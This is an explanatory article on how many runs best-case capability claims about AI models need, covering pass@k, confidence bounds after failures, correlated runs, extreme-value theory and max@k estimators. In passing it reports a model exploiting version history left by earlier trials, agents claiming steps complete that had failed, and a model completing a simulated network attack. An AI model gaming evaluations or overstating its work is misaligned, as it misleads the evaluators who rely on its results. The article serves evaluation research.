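# How many runs a best-case claim about an AI model needs, and what correlation between runs changes

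## What a best-case capability claim says

A large language model writes by sampling: at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, or token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two attempts at the same task can therefore proceed differently and have different results, so evaluators often run a task several times before they report a result. Results can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to pick the most likely token every time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software issues, and found that the score of a single pass had a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points at that setting.

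An evaluator who runs a task several times can report the average result or the best one. Suppose a model fails a task nine times and succeeds on the tenth. The evaluator can fairly write that the model is able to do the task. She can also estimate its success rate at 10%, but ten attempts give an imprecise estimate, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%. If her budget had run out after nine attempts, she would have seen only failures and might have written that the model cannot do the task. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 39% chance of failing nine times in a row.

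A run is one attempt at a task (sometimes called a "trial"), and a benchmark run is one pass through all the tasks in a benchmark. An evaluator's pool is the set of runs she has collected. Runs belong in the same pool only if they share a condition, which means the same prompt, tools, token budget, settings, and scaffold (the program that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions). The condition also includes hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-percentage-point gap in scores on one coding benchmark between the tightest and the most generous computing resources, with the model and scaffold unchanged.

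### Existence, expected best, ceiling

"The model can do this task at least sometimes" is an existence claim, so one verified success is enough to prove it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat such a success as a lower bound on what the system can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also used lower-bound wording in April 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network.

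Verification matters more for a best-case claim than for an average. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing produces at least one right answer in ten runs 94% of the time. A faulty grader can also produce a false success. If it wrongly accepts one failed run in a hundred, the average hardly changes, but a hundred runs on an impossible task will include at least one false success 63% of the time. Graders do have such flaws. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked their own graders while developing *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, and on one task a background process could overwrite the file that held the score.

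Even a genuine success shows what a model can do only under the conditions tested. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted everyday hazards in an agent's surroundings, such as a message from a third party asking for a change the user never wanted. For 12 of 13 models, the best of four tries with the hazards scored lower than a single try without them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores were 44% and 93%.

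A different kind of claim gives the expected best result at a stated number of runs. When a run can only pass or fail, the usual measure is coverage, written pass@k, which is the share of tasks the model is expected to solve at least once in k runs. When runs earn graded scores, the equivalent is max@k, the expected highest score among k runs. Both measures never fall as k grows, and they can rise, so a figure without its k is incomplete. If its runs are independent, a model that succeeds on a task one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of 65% on that task.

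A model that succeeds in fewer runs can still solve more tasks at least once, so the choice between average and best can change which model ranks higher. Zeng and colleagues gave each model four runs per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of its runs and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 10.1%, but Argon solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once and Fable 24.6%. Those percentages work out to about 49 successful runs across 17 tasks for Fable and about 28 across 19 for Argon. Argon's lead in tasks solved at least once is only two tasks, and the confidence intervals of the two averages overlap, so these results are too weak to rank the models.

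A ceiling claim is the claim that a model cannot do a task, or cannot exceed a given score. No number of failures can fully prove it. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, point out that standard sampling gives every valid output a nonzero probability, so a literal "cannot" is nearly always false. They replace it with the claim that the success rate is below a threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. After 256 failures out of 256, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.2%. After nine failures out of nine, the same calculation shows only that the rate is below about 28%.

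Short strings of failures mislead in practice. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. It reports that, on physics problems the other model had got wrong eight times out of eight, the trained models solved 14% at first and 23% after 24 more samples, while the untrained models went from 11% to 27%. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran a small coding model eight times on each of 128 tasks and found 83 that it never solved. (AI agents ran those experiments and wrote the text, so the work deserves less weight.) A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each run would fail all eight runs 43% of the time.

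Longer strings of failures can look more conclusive than they are. The research group Epoch AI took ten problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, that GPT-5 had failed in all of 32 runs, and sampled each one 100 more times. GPT-5 solved none of them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) says that such experiments still cannot distinguish a zero chance from a small one. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it needs 709 samples for an even chance of solving the problem at least once.

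The test condition may also hold the model back. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. The task itself may be at fault too. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a score of zero over many trials is "most often a signal of a broken task". Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds. That seems right for claims about everything a model could be made to do. A claim limited to a stated condition, threshold and confidence level is defensible, though it covers far less.

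A best-case capability claim also goes out of date quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, AISI's other attack simulation. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had completed it in three of ten attempts. The later result does not refute the earlier one, because the checkpoint had changed, but the claim that "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" was out of date after about a month.

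*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses "capability ceiling" in another sense, to mean the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs. That share is coverage at k = 3, and a fourth run could raise it.

### Two maxima from the same runs

"Best of three runs" is ambiguous when a benchmark has more than one task. In this invented example, a model makes three passes through four tasks.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Solved at least once |
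|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | solved | failed | failed | yes |
| Task B | failed | solved | failed | yes |
| Task C | failed | failed | solved | yes |
| Task D | failed | failed | failed | no |
| Score | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

The best benchmark run, meaning the highest total from any single pass, is 25%, the same as the average. Coverage over the same twelve attempts is 75%. If all three successes were moved into Run 1, the average and coverage would stay the same, but the best benchmark run would rise to 75%. It can't exceed coverage, because every task solved in the best pass also counts towards coverage.

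Real benchmarks tend to resemble the table as printed, since good luck on one task usually coincides with bad luck on another. On *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems with graded scores, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6% in three passes with one scaffold. The best pass beat the average by 1.4 points. Scores on single tasks varied far more, with an average gap of 15.4 points between the best and worst of three runs across all combinations of task and scaffold. The best of three scores always exceeds their mean by at least a third of the gap between best and worst, so picking the best run for each task would add 5 points or more on average.

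The gap between the two maxima is wider with pass-or-fail tasks and more runs. In October 2025, GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath's problems in a typical run, which was also the best single-run score Epoch AI had seen from any model. Over 32 runs, it solved 46% of the problems at least once. Pooling every run of every model Epoch had on file raised that share to 57%, which no user of a single model could have obtained.

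### Who needs the best case, and who needs the average

Epoch advised people who want a model to solve such problems to look at the 29%, and people who want to know what is "within reach" to look at the 57%. The best case matters when attempts are easy to repeat and one success is enough. A programmer can discard nine broken patches and keep the tenth. An attacker may need to take over a network only once, so three successes in ten attempts are nearly as useful to him as ten. An evaluator who reported only that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps would have left out that it sometimes completed all of them.

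However, the programmer gains from ten attempts only if she can tell which one worked, and the agent's own report is poor evidence of that. When agents in the tests by Zeng and colleagues reported a step as complete and named no shortcoming, the step still failed 57% of the time. The attacker's first try may set off alarms. AISI notes that its simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert, which makes repeated attempts look less risky than they would be against a guarded network.

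Other users, such as a customer using an airline's AI booking agent, get only one attempt, so the agent's best result out of ten doesn't matter to them. For such products, Anthropic recommends measuring the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is stricter than the average success rate. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time.

### Why runs on one task resemble one another

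The probabilities above treat the runs on a task as independent draws. It is hard to tell whether they are independent, because the usual statistic, the intraclass correlation (ICC), mixes two different things. The ICC is the correlation between two results from the same group, here two runs on the same task. It is 0 when one result carries no information about the other and 1 when the two always agree.

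Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. The model solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, and its runs do not affect one another. If someone picks a task at random, the first run has a 50% chance of success. If that run succeeds, the task is probably the easy one, and the next run on it has an 82% chance of success. The ICC is the variance between the two success rates (0.16) divided by the total variance of a single result (0.25), which is 0.64. This correlation comes entirely from difficulty spread, the variation between tasks in the model's chance of success. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) define the ICC the same way in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

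Now suppose that both tasks have a success rate of 50%, but the evaluator's system sends all runs on a task to one server, and half the servers are short of memory. The model succeeds 90% of the time on a server with enough memory and 10% of the time on one without. The arithmetic is the same and the ICC is again 0.64, but the cause is within-task dependence, meaning that the runs on a task remain correlated even after its success rate is fixed. This matters for best-case claims because ten runs that share a server all fail 17% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for ten independent runs at a success rate of 50%.

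Runs can be dependent in two ways, and both occur in practice. One run can directly affect another, as when Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Runs can also share a hidden cause, such as exhausted memory. Anthropic has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it has not measured the effect formally.

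One batch of runs per task is not enough to separate the task's difficulty from a cause shared by all the runs, such as a bad server. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) sets out the standard model, in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, a task effect and an error for each trial. The model has no term for a shared cause, so the task effect includes it and it is mistaken for difficulty. Zhou and colleagues assume that runs are independent given the problem. They acknowledge that caching or drift in the provider's service would break this assumption and that they did not monitor for either.

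The ICC also depends on how runs are grouped. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) computes its ICC between agent configurations. It warns that pooling several tasks would count differences between task averages as differences between configurations, which would make the pooled ICC higher than the ICC for any individual task.

To separate task difficulty from dependence between runs, an evaluator has to repeat the batch on other servers or other days. A task that failed because of a bad server may now succeed, while a hard task will still be hard. She can also specify the server's memory in the condition. The single 50% success rate then becomes two rates, 90% on one kind of server and 10% on the other, and the runs on each kind are independent again.

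## How the maximum of independent runs behaves

If an evaluator has specified the condition tightly enough for the runs to be independent, she can calculate the distribution of the best score from the distribution of a single run's score. Let F(x) be the probability that one run scores x or less. The best of n runs scores x or less only if every run does, and independent probabilities multiply, so this happens with probability F(x)ⁿ. Suppose a model scores 80 or less in 90% of its runs. The best of ten runs is then 80 or less with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and above 80 with probability about 65%. The formula is exact for any number of runs and any kind of score.

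### How many runs it takes to reach the top

An evaluator rarely knows F, but she can still calculate how many runs she needs to reach the top of it. Let q be the top fraction she wants to reach, such as the best 5% of the scores the model would produce under the same condition. One run misses that fraction with probability 1 − q, and n runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If she accepts a probability δ of missing, she sets (1 − q)ⁿ = δ and takes logarithms:

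n = ln δ / ln(1 − q)

With q and δ both at 5%, the answer is 58.4, so she needs 59 runs. For the top 1% she needs 299.

| Target | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Top 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| Top 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| Top 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| Top 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more runs, while moving the target from the top 5% of outcomes to the top 1% takes five times as many.

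*Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) credits the method to the statistician Samuel Wilks, who published it in 1941. Nuclear engineers use it to check reactor designs. They run a computer model of the reactor 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and treat the highest output as a limit that at least 95% of outcomes will not exceed. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* explains that further runs may exceed such a limit, but only a bounded share of them will. For the highest of 100 runs, that share is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence.

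Few published best scores come from 59 runs. With ten runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the best score falls in the top 26% of the model's distribution. With three runs, as on PLE, that range widens to the top 63%, and the best score has a one in eight chance of falling in the bottom half.

The 59-run rule makes the maximum likely to exceed the 95th percentile, but it does not limit how far above that percentile the maximum can be. Pál and Makai (2013) criticise the rule for this in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*. They drew batches of 59 numbers from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and recorded the highest number in each batch. The first batch had a maximum of about 45. Over the next 1,000 batches, the maximum ranged from 22 to 132, a sixfold variation. The true 95th percentile of that distribution is about 28, and roughly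 940 of the 1,000 maxima exceeded it, close to the 952 that theory predicts.

Pál and Makai also show that if an evaluator repeats a whole batch, the second batch's maximum has a 50% chance of beating the first's, because neither batch has an advantage over the other. The chance is 50% only before she has seen the first result. Their first batch was lucky, and only 234 of the 1,000 later batches beat its maximum.

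If ties are impossible, the highest score in eleven independent runs is equally likely to come from any of them, so the eleventh run has a 1-in-11 chance of beating the first ten. The best of ten further runs has an even chance of beating the first ten. After 59 runs, the next one has a 1-in-60 chance of setting a new record.

### When a run can only pass or fail

On a pass-or-fail task, the success rate p takes the place of q, and n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table then gives the number of runs needed for at least one success. A task the model solves 1% of the time needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of a success. The ten-step problem that needed 709 runs for an even chance needs 3,067 for a 95% chance.

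Suppose all n independent runs fail, and let p be the success rate on each run. The upper 95% confidence bound on p is the value at which n straight failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule is slightly too cautious for short strings of failures. After ten failures it gives a bound of 30%, when the exact bound is 26%, but after 100 it gives 3%, close to the exact 2.95%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples above 30.

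Medical researchers have worried about this problem for decades, because a small trial in which no patient is harmed can make a drug look harmless. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also tells researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm. The equivalent question for an AI evaluation is whether the grader would have recognised a success, since any solution it wrongly rejects is counted as a failure when the rule of three is applied.

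In Epoch AI's follow-up on FrontierMath, GPT-5 failed each of ten problems in 100 new runs. By the rule, its success rate on any one of them is probably below 3%. Including each problem's 32 earlier failures would lower the bound to 2.2%, but Epoch chose the problems because of those failures, so it can't fairly count them again. Across all ten problems, GPT-5 failed 1,000 new runs, so its average success rate is probably below 0.3%. Its rate on one problem could still be close to 3% if its rates on the other nine were near zero.

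Getting enough consecutive failures to support a ceiling claim is hard, even when the claim is true. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) studies a rule that declares a success rate "practically zero", meaning below a chosen tolerance, after enough consecutive failures. For a tolerance of 1%, the rule requires 299. If the true rate is 0.5%, which is within the tolerance, 299 straight failures occur only 22% of the time. In the other 78% of cases, at least one success occurs and the evaluator can't make the claim, although it's correct. The chance of 299 straight failures reaches 80% only when the true rate is down to about 0.075%.

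She can improve her odds a little by planning 473 runs and allowing one success. That design also supports the claim "below 1%" with 95% confidence, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes it 32% of the time. She has to choose the design before she starts. If she begins with 299 runs and extends the test only if she sees a success, she gives herself two chances to make the claim, and her risk of making it wrongly rises above 5%.

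The same approach applies to graded scores. Pál and Makai recommend fixing the safety limit first and then counting how many runs stay below it, instead of treating the highest run as the limit. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model "rarely scores above 80" can count each score above 80 as a success and every other score as a failure, so that her conclusion doesn't depend on how high the top score was.

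### Three kinds of tail

The number of points an evaluator would gain from more runs depends on the upper tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly high scores become rare. The main result on the subject is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which concerns the best of n scores, shifted and rescaled as n grows. If the distribution of that rescaled score settles on a fixed shape with some spread, the shape must belong to one of three types. The theorem is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages, but it doesn't guarantee that the distribution will settle.

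Three simple distributions lead to the three types, and each derivation uses the fact that (1 − c/n)ⁿ approaches e⁻ᶜ as n grows.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that F(x) = x, the chance that the best of n scores is at least y/n short of 1 is (1 − y/n)ⁿ, or about e⁻ʸ. The typical gap between the best score and 1 therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This is the Weibull type, which requires scores to have a finite upper limit.

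If scores are exponential, a run exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ. At x = ln n + y that probability is e⁻ʸ/n, so the best of n runs stays below ln n + y with probability close to exp(−e⁻ʸ). As n grows, the distribution of the best score moves up with ln n and its width stays the same. This limiting shape, called the Gumbel type, also applies to most light-tailed distributions, including the normal, and to some capped distributions whose scores thin out very quickly near the cap.

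Suppose scores have a heavy tail, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding any x above 1. The chance of exceeding x = y × n^(1/3) is then 1/(y³n), so the best of n scores stays below that level with probability close to exp(−1/y³), which is a distribution of the Fréchet type. Increasing the number of runs multiplies the typical best score instead of adding to it, so the spread grows as well.

In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) write all three types as a single formula with a shape parameter that is negative for distributions with a finite limit of the first kind, zero for light tails and positive for heavy ones. They note that a large majority of well-known distributions fall into one of these classes.

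The table below scales each distribution so that a single run has a standard deviation of 1. Each cell shows how far the best score is expected to exceed the model's average, with the standard deviation of the best score in brackets. The normal row uses approximate formulas from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues. The last row shows the average of the runs for comparison.

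| Scores | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 (1) | 1.42 (0.29) | 1.70 (0.034) | 1.73 (0.0035) |
| Normal | 0 (1) | 1.54 (0.59) | 2.50 (0.43) | 3.24 (0.35) |
| Exponential | 0 (1) | 1.93 (1.24) | 4.19 (1.28) | 6.49 (1.28) |
| Heavy tail (1/x³) | 0 (1) | 1.67 (2.27) | 5.53 (4.92) | 13.9 (10.6) |
| Average of the runs | 0 (1) | 0 (0.32) | 0 (0.10) | 0 (0.03) |

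The spread of an average of n runs shrinks as 1/√n for any distribution with finite variance, so quadrupling the number of runs halves it. How the spread of the maximum changes with n depends on the distribution. It shrinks roughly as 1/n if the scores are uniform, much faster than for an average, but doesn't shrink at all if they are exponential.

Normal scores fall in between. *Maxima of log-correlated fields* (2021) gives the scale of the normal maximum over n runs as 1/√(2 ln n). This scale declines so slowly that halving it requires raising the number of runs to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

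Heavy tails can occur on open-ended measures, such as the money an agent makes in a simulated business, but not on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. A page from San José State University shows that, for a distribution with infinite variance, the expected maximum rises almost in proportion to the number of samples. A single best result on such a measure is of very little use for predicting the next one.

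Research on language models uses the same mathematics to study "best-of-n" sampling, in which a model writes several answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, found that the scores in their experiments resembled a mixture of normal distributions, and their formula for what best-of-n selects includes the √(2 ln n) from the normal maximum. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a simplified case in which each answer is a number and the judge picks the one closest to a known target. With k answers, the nearest answer's distance from the target shrinks as 1/k, so the squared error shrinks as 1/k². The gains run out so fast because the error has a finite limit of zero.

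According to both papers, the highest-scoring answer may not be the best one. Halder and Pehlevan show that error rises beyond a certain number of samples if the judge's target is far enough from the true one. Faria and Smith saw best-of-n get worse with more samples in their experiments. Grading error can likewise inflate the best score on a benchmark. Suppose a score is the sum of a run's true quality and an independent grading error, both normal with the same variance. The best of 100 scores is then about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and on average half of that gap is grading error.

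### Why a small spread does not reveal a ceiling

An evaluator can't infer how close a model is to its limit from the spread of its best scores unless she already knows the shape of the tail. Suppose she takes the best of 100 runs, repeats this several times, and finds that the best scores have a standard deviation of one point. If the model's scores are uniform, the limit is about one point above the expected best. If they are normal, there is no limit, and the best of 10,000 runs would be about 3.1 points higher on average than the best of 100. The gain would be 3.6 points with exponential scores and 5.4 with the heavy-tailed ones.

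Part of the confusion comes from mixing up rank and score. For any continuous distribution, the percentile of a random run is uniformly distributed, so the uniform row of the table describes the percentile of the best run whatever the scores look like. The best of 1,000 runs is on average at the 99.9th percentile, give or take a tenth of a percentile point, so the evaluator can be very sure that her best run ranks near the top. But 1,000 runs contain very little information about how far scores extend above the 99.9th percentile.

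A model may also have an approach that it rarely uses. Suppose it normally scores around 60, with a standard deviation of 2, but in one run out of 1,000 it tries a different method and scores 90. A batch of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing no such run. The best score in those batches averages 65, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and nothing in them shows that the model can score 90. The evaluator would need 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a 90 at least once.

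These spreads are for fresh, independent batches of runs. Best scores from large random subsets of a single pool vary even less, because the subsets share many of the same runs.

### A benchmark of 100 tasks

The score on a benchmark run is a total over many tasks, so high scores are rare even when the model is likely to solve each task at least once over repeated runs. Suppose a model always solves 40 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, never solves another 40, and solves each of the remaining 20 half the time, independently of the others.

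The average score is 50. Only the 20 uncertain tasks vary, so the score is 40 plus the number of heads in 20 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Applying F(x)ⁿ to that distribution gives an expected best of 53.4 for ten benchmark runs. Coverage over the same ten runs is about 60, since the model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing all ten attempts at a task it solves half the time.

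| Benchmark runs | Average score | Expected best run | Standard deviation of the best run | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2.2 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 53.4 | 1.3 | 60 |
| 100 | 50 | 55.5 | 0.9 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 56.9 | 0.7 | 60 |

The model scores 60 in a single run only if all 20 tosses come up heads, which happens about once in a million runs. The evaluator would need about 3.1 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing that score, but only nine for a 95% chance that the model has solved each of the 60 tasks at least once.

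Even though this benchmark has a true ceiling of 60, a small spread in the best score doesn't mean that score is close to the ceiling. After 1,000 runs, the best score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but its expected value is 3.1 points below the ceiling, more than four times the standard deviation.

If all 20 uncertain tasks succeeded or failed together, the best of ten benchmark runs would almost certainly reach 60.

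Coverage is more accurate here, but it would be just as misleading if the model solved each of the 40 hopeless tasks once in 1,000 attempts rather than never. Its average score would rise by 0.04 points, too little to notice. Ten benchmark runs would have a 67% chance of containing no success on any of these tasks, so measured coverage would probably still be 60. Over 1,000 runs, it would reach about 85.

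### Where the limit theorem is a poor guide

The formula F(x)ⁿ is exact for any n, but the limit theorem only describes what happens as n grows without bound. Evaluators who run a model three or ten times are far from that limit.

*A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (2019) notes that the expected maximum of n normal scores has no known closed form for general n, so writers often use the approximation √(2 ln n). For ten runs it gives 2.15 standard deviations, but the correct value is 1.54. Even for 1,000 runs it is too high by almost half a standard deviation. An expansion with correction terms in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives 1.63 for ten runs and 3.27 for 1,000, which is close enough for most purposes.

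The Gumbel limit is less accurate for very unusual scores than for typical ones. For the best of 1,000 normal scores, the Gumbel formula gives a 3.7% chance of exceeding the average by more than 4 standard deviations, while the exact figure is 3.1%. For 5 standard deviations it gives 0.09%, about three times the exact figure. Zapata (2025), in *Sharp large deviation estimates for Gaussian extrema*, derives more accurate estimates for such extreme scores. These errors arise even when the evaluator knows that the scores are normal. If she has to estimate the tail from her own runs, both the estimate and any forecast based on it rest on very little data, because the standard methods use only the highest few scores, as Engelke and colleagues explain.

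Coarse scores cause a different problem, because the theorem works best for scores that vary smoothly. A benchmark of 100 pass-or-fail tasks can only produce whole numbers. In the 100-task example, two batches of ten runs have the same best score 22% of the time, so the second batch beats the first 39% of the time rather than 50%. In the extreme case of a single pass-or-fail task, the best result is either 0 or 1, and the only useful quantity is (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that all n runs fail.

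The 100-task example also has no limit of the kind that the theorem describes. The highest possible score is 60, so with enough runs the best score reaches 60 and stays there, and no rescaling can keep its distribution spread out. Before that point, the best score behaves much like the maximum of normal scores. The normal formula is accurate to within a tenth of a point for the best of ten runs, but for ten million runs it gives nearly 62, which is above the highest possible score.

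A hard cap at 100% produces the same kind of error after far fewer runs if the model already scores well. With an average of 95% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the normal formula puts the best of 1,000 benchmark runs at almost 105%. In practice, the top runs tie at 100%. If a model gets 100% in one run out of 20, the best of 59 runs will be 100% in 95 batches out of 100, so the best score will barely vary between batches. The cap is a limit of the benchmark, and the same model could still have a lot of room to improve on harder tasks.

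## Estimating the maximum from random subsets of a pool

An evaluator who doesn't know the distribution of a model's scores has to estimate the expected best score from the runs she has. A common procedure is to take a pool of B runs, draw many random subsets of k runs from it, and record the highest score in each subset. The average of those maxima is her estimate of the expected best score from k runs, and she can plot their standard deviation as a band around it. Repeating this for every k from 1 to B gives a curve of the estimated best score against the number of runs.

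If the runs are independent, the average is a sound estimate, but the band doesn't measure how uncertain that estimate is.

### Formulas that replace the drawing

The evaluator doesn't need to draw any subsets, because she can count them. Suppose c of the B runs on a pass-or-fail task succeeded, and write C(B, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from B. A subset contains no success only if all k of its runs come from the B − c failures, and there are C(B − c, k) subsets like that. The share of subsets with at least one success is therefore:

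pass@k = 1 − C(B − c, k) / C(B, k)

With three successes in 20 runs, pass@5 is 1 − 6,188/15,504, or 60%.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, credit this estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues and give a new proof that it is unbiased. This means its average over many pools equals the true chance of at least one success in k fresh runs. The proof uses the fact that k runs picked at random from a pool of independent runs are also independent. Each subset therefore gives the right answer on average, and so does the mean over all subsets.

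On a benchmark, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that applying it to the overall pass rate generally gives a different quantity. If a model solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass@10 is 83%. Applying the formula to the overall pass rate of 50% would give 99.9%.

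For graded scores, she sorts the runs from lowest to highest, s₁ to s_B. The i-th score is a subset's maximum if the subset contains that run and takes its other k − 1 runs from the i − 1 below it. That happens in C(i − 1, k − 1) subsets, so the estimate is a weighted sum of the sorted scores:

max@k = [C(k − 1, k − 1) × s_k + … + C(B − 1, k − 1) × s_B] / C(B, k)

Suppose five runs score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 70. Of the ten possible subsets of three runs, six have a maximum of 70, three have a maximum of 55 and one has a maximum of 50, so the expected best of three is 63.5. At k = 1, every run has the same weight and the estimate is the ordinary average. At k = B, where the subset is the whole pool, the highest run has all the weight.

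These formulas also remove the noise from drawing subsets at random. A pool of 20 runs has 184,756 subsets of ten, and an evaluator who draws only 1,000 of them gets a slightly different answer each time. Drawing more subsets brings the estimate closer to the formula's answer but adds no information about the model, because the pool still has only 20 runs.

Both formulas work only when k is at most B, the number of runs in the pool. Walder and Karkhanis show that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists for a pool of fewer than k runs. The average of any estimate computed from B pass-or-fail results is a polynomial in the success rate p of degree at most B, whereas the true value, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, has degree k. To estimate the best of 100 from 20 runs, an evaluator has to accept some bias or assume something about the model that the runs can't confirm.

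### Three ways of counting

An unbiased estimate from any one pool can still be far from the true value. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared the unbiased estimator with two alternatives in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They studied hyperparameter search, in which researchers train a model many times with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the best version. Each "run" is a newly trained model, not another attempt by the same one. The formulas also apply to repeated attempts because they require only independent draws from one distribution.

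All three estimators average the maximum over groups of k runs from the pool, but they count the groups differently:

- Subsets: no run appears twice in a group, and order doesn't matter. This is the unbiased max@k estimator above.
- Strings: a run can appear more than once, and each order counts separately. This is the same as drawing k runs with replacement.
- Multisets: a run can appear more than once, but groups that differ only in order count once.

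Counting ordered groups without repetition gives the same estimate as counting subsets, because every subset of k runs can be put in the same number of orders. The table shows the three estimators' values for the best of three runs, calculated from the five runs above.

| | Weight on 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 70 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 63.5 |
| Strings | 0.8% | 5.6% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 48.8% | 60.9 |
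| Multisets | 2.9% | 8.6% | 17.1% | 28.6% | 42.9% | 59.3 |

Repetition lowers the estimate because a group with a repeated run has fewer different scores to take the maximum from. Multisets lower it further because they give groups with repeated runs more weight. Among strings of three, a group with three different runs counts six times (once for each order), while a group with the same run three times counts once. Among multisets, both count once. Dodge and colleagues prove that the multiset estimator is always at least as biased as the string estimator.

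Dodge and colleagues compared the estimators' errors on simulated pools of 30 scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.07. They first found the true expected maximum for each k from 1 to 30 by drawing 50,000 samples from a large bag of such scores. They then applied each estimator to 10,000 pools. The subset estimator was right on average but varied most between pools. The multiset estimator varied least but had the largest bias. The string estimator had the lowest mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, and they recommend it.

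The differences are largest at k = B. On a 100-point scale, the expected best of 30 such scores is about 74.3. The string estimator falls short of that by 1.4 points on average and the multiset estimator by 2.1. The subset estimate at k = 30 is the pool's highest score, which has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

Dodge and colleagues also tested how often each estimator leads to the wrong choice of model. They trained two text classifiers, a convolutional neural network and a simpler linear model, 100 times each. With all 100 runs, the neural network scored higher under all three estimators. The researchers then drew 50,000 smaller pools for each size from 15 to 30 and counted how often the linear model scored higher instead. This happened most often with the subset estimator.

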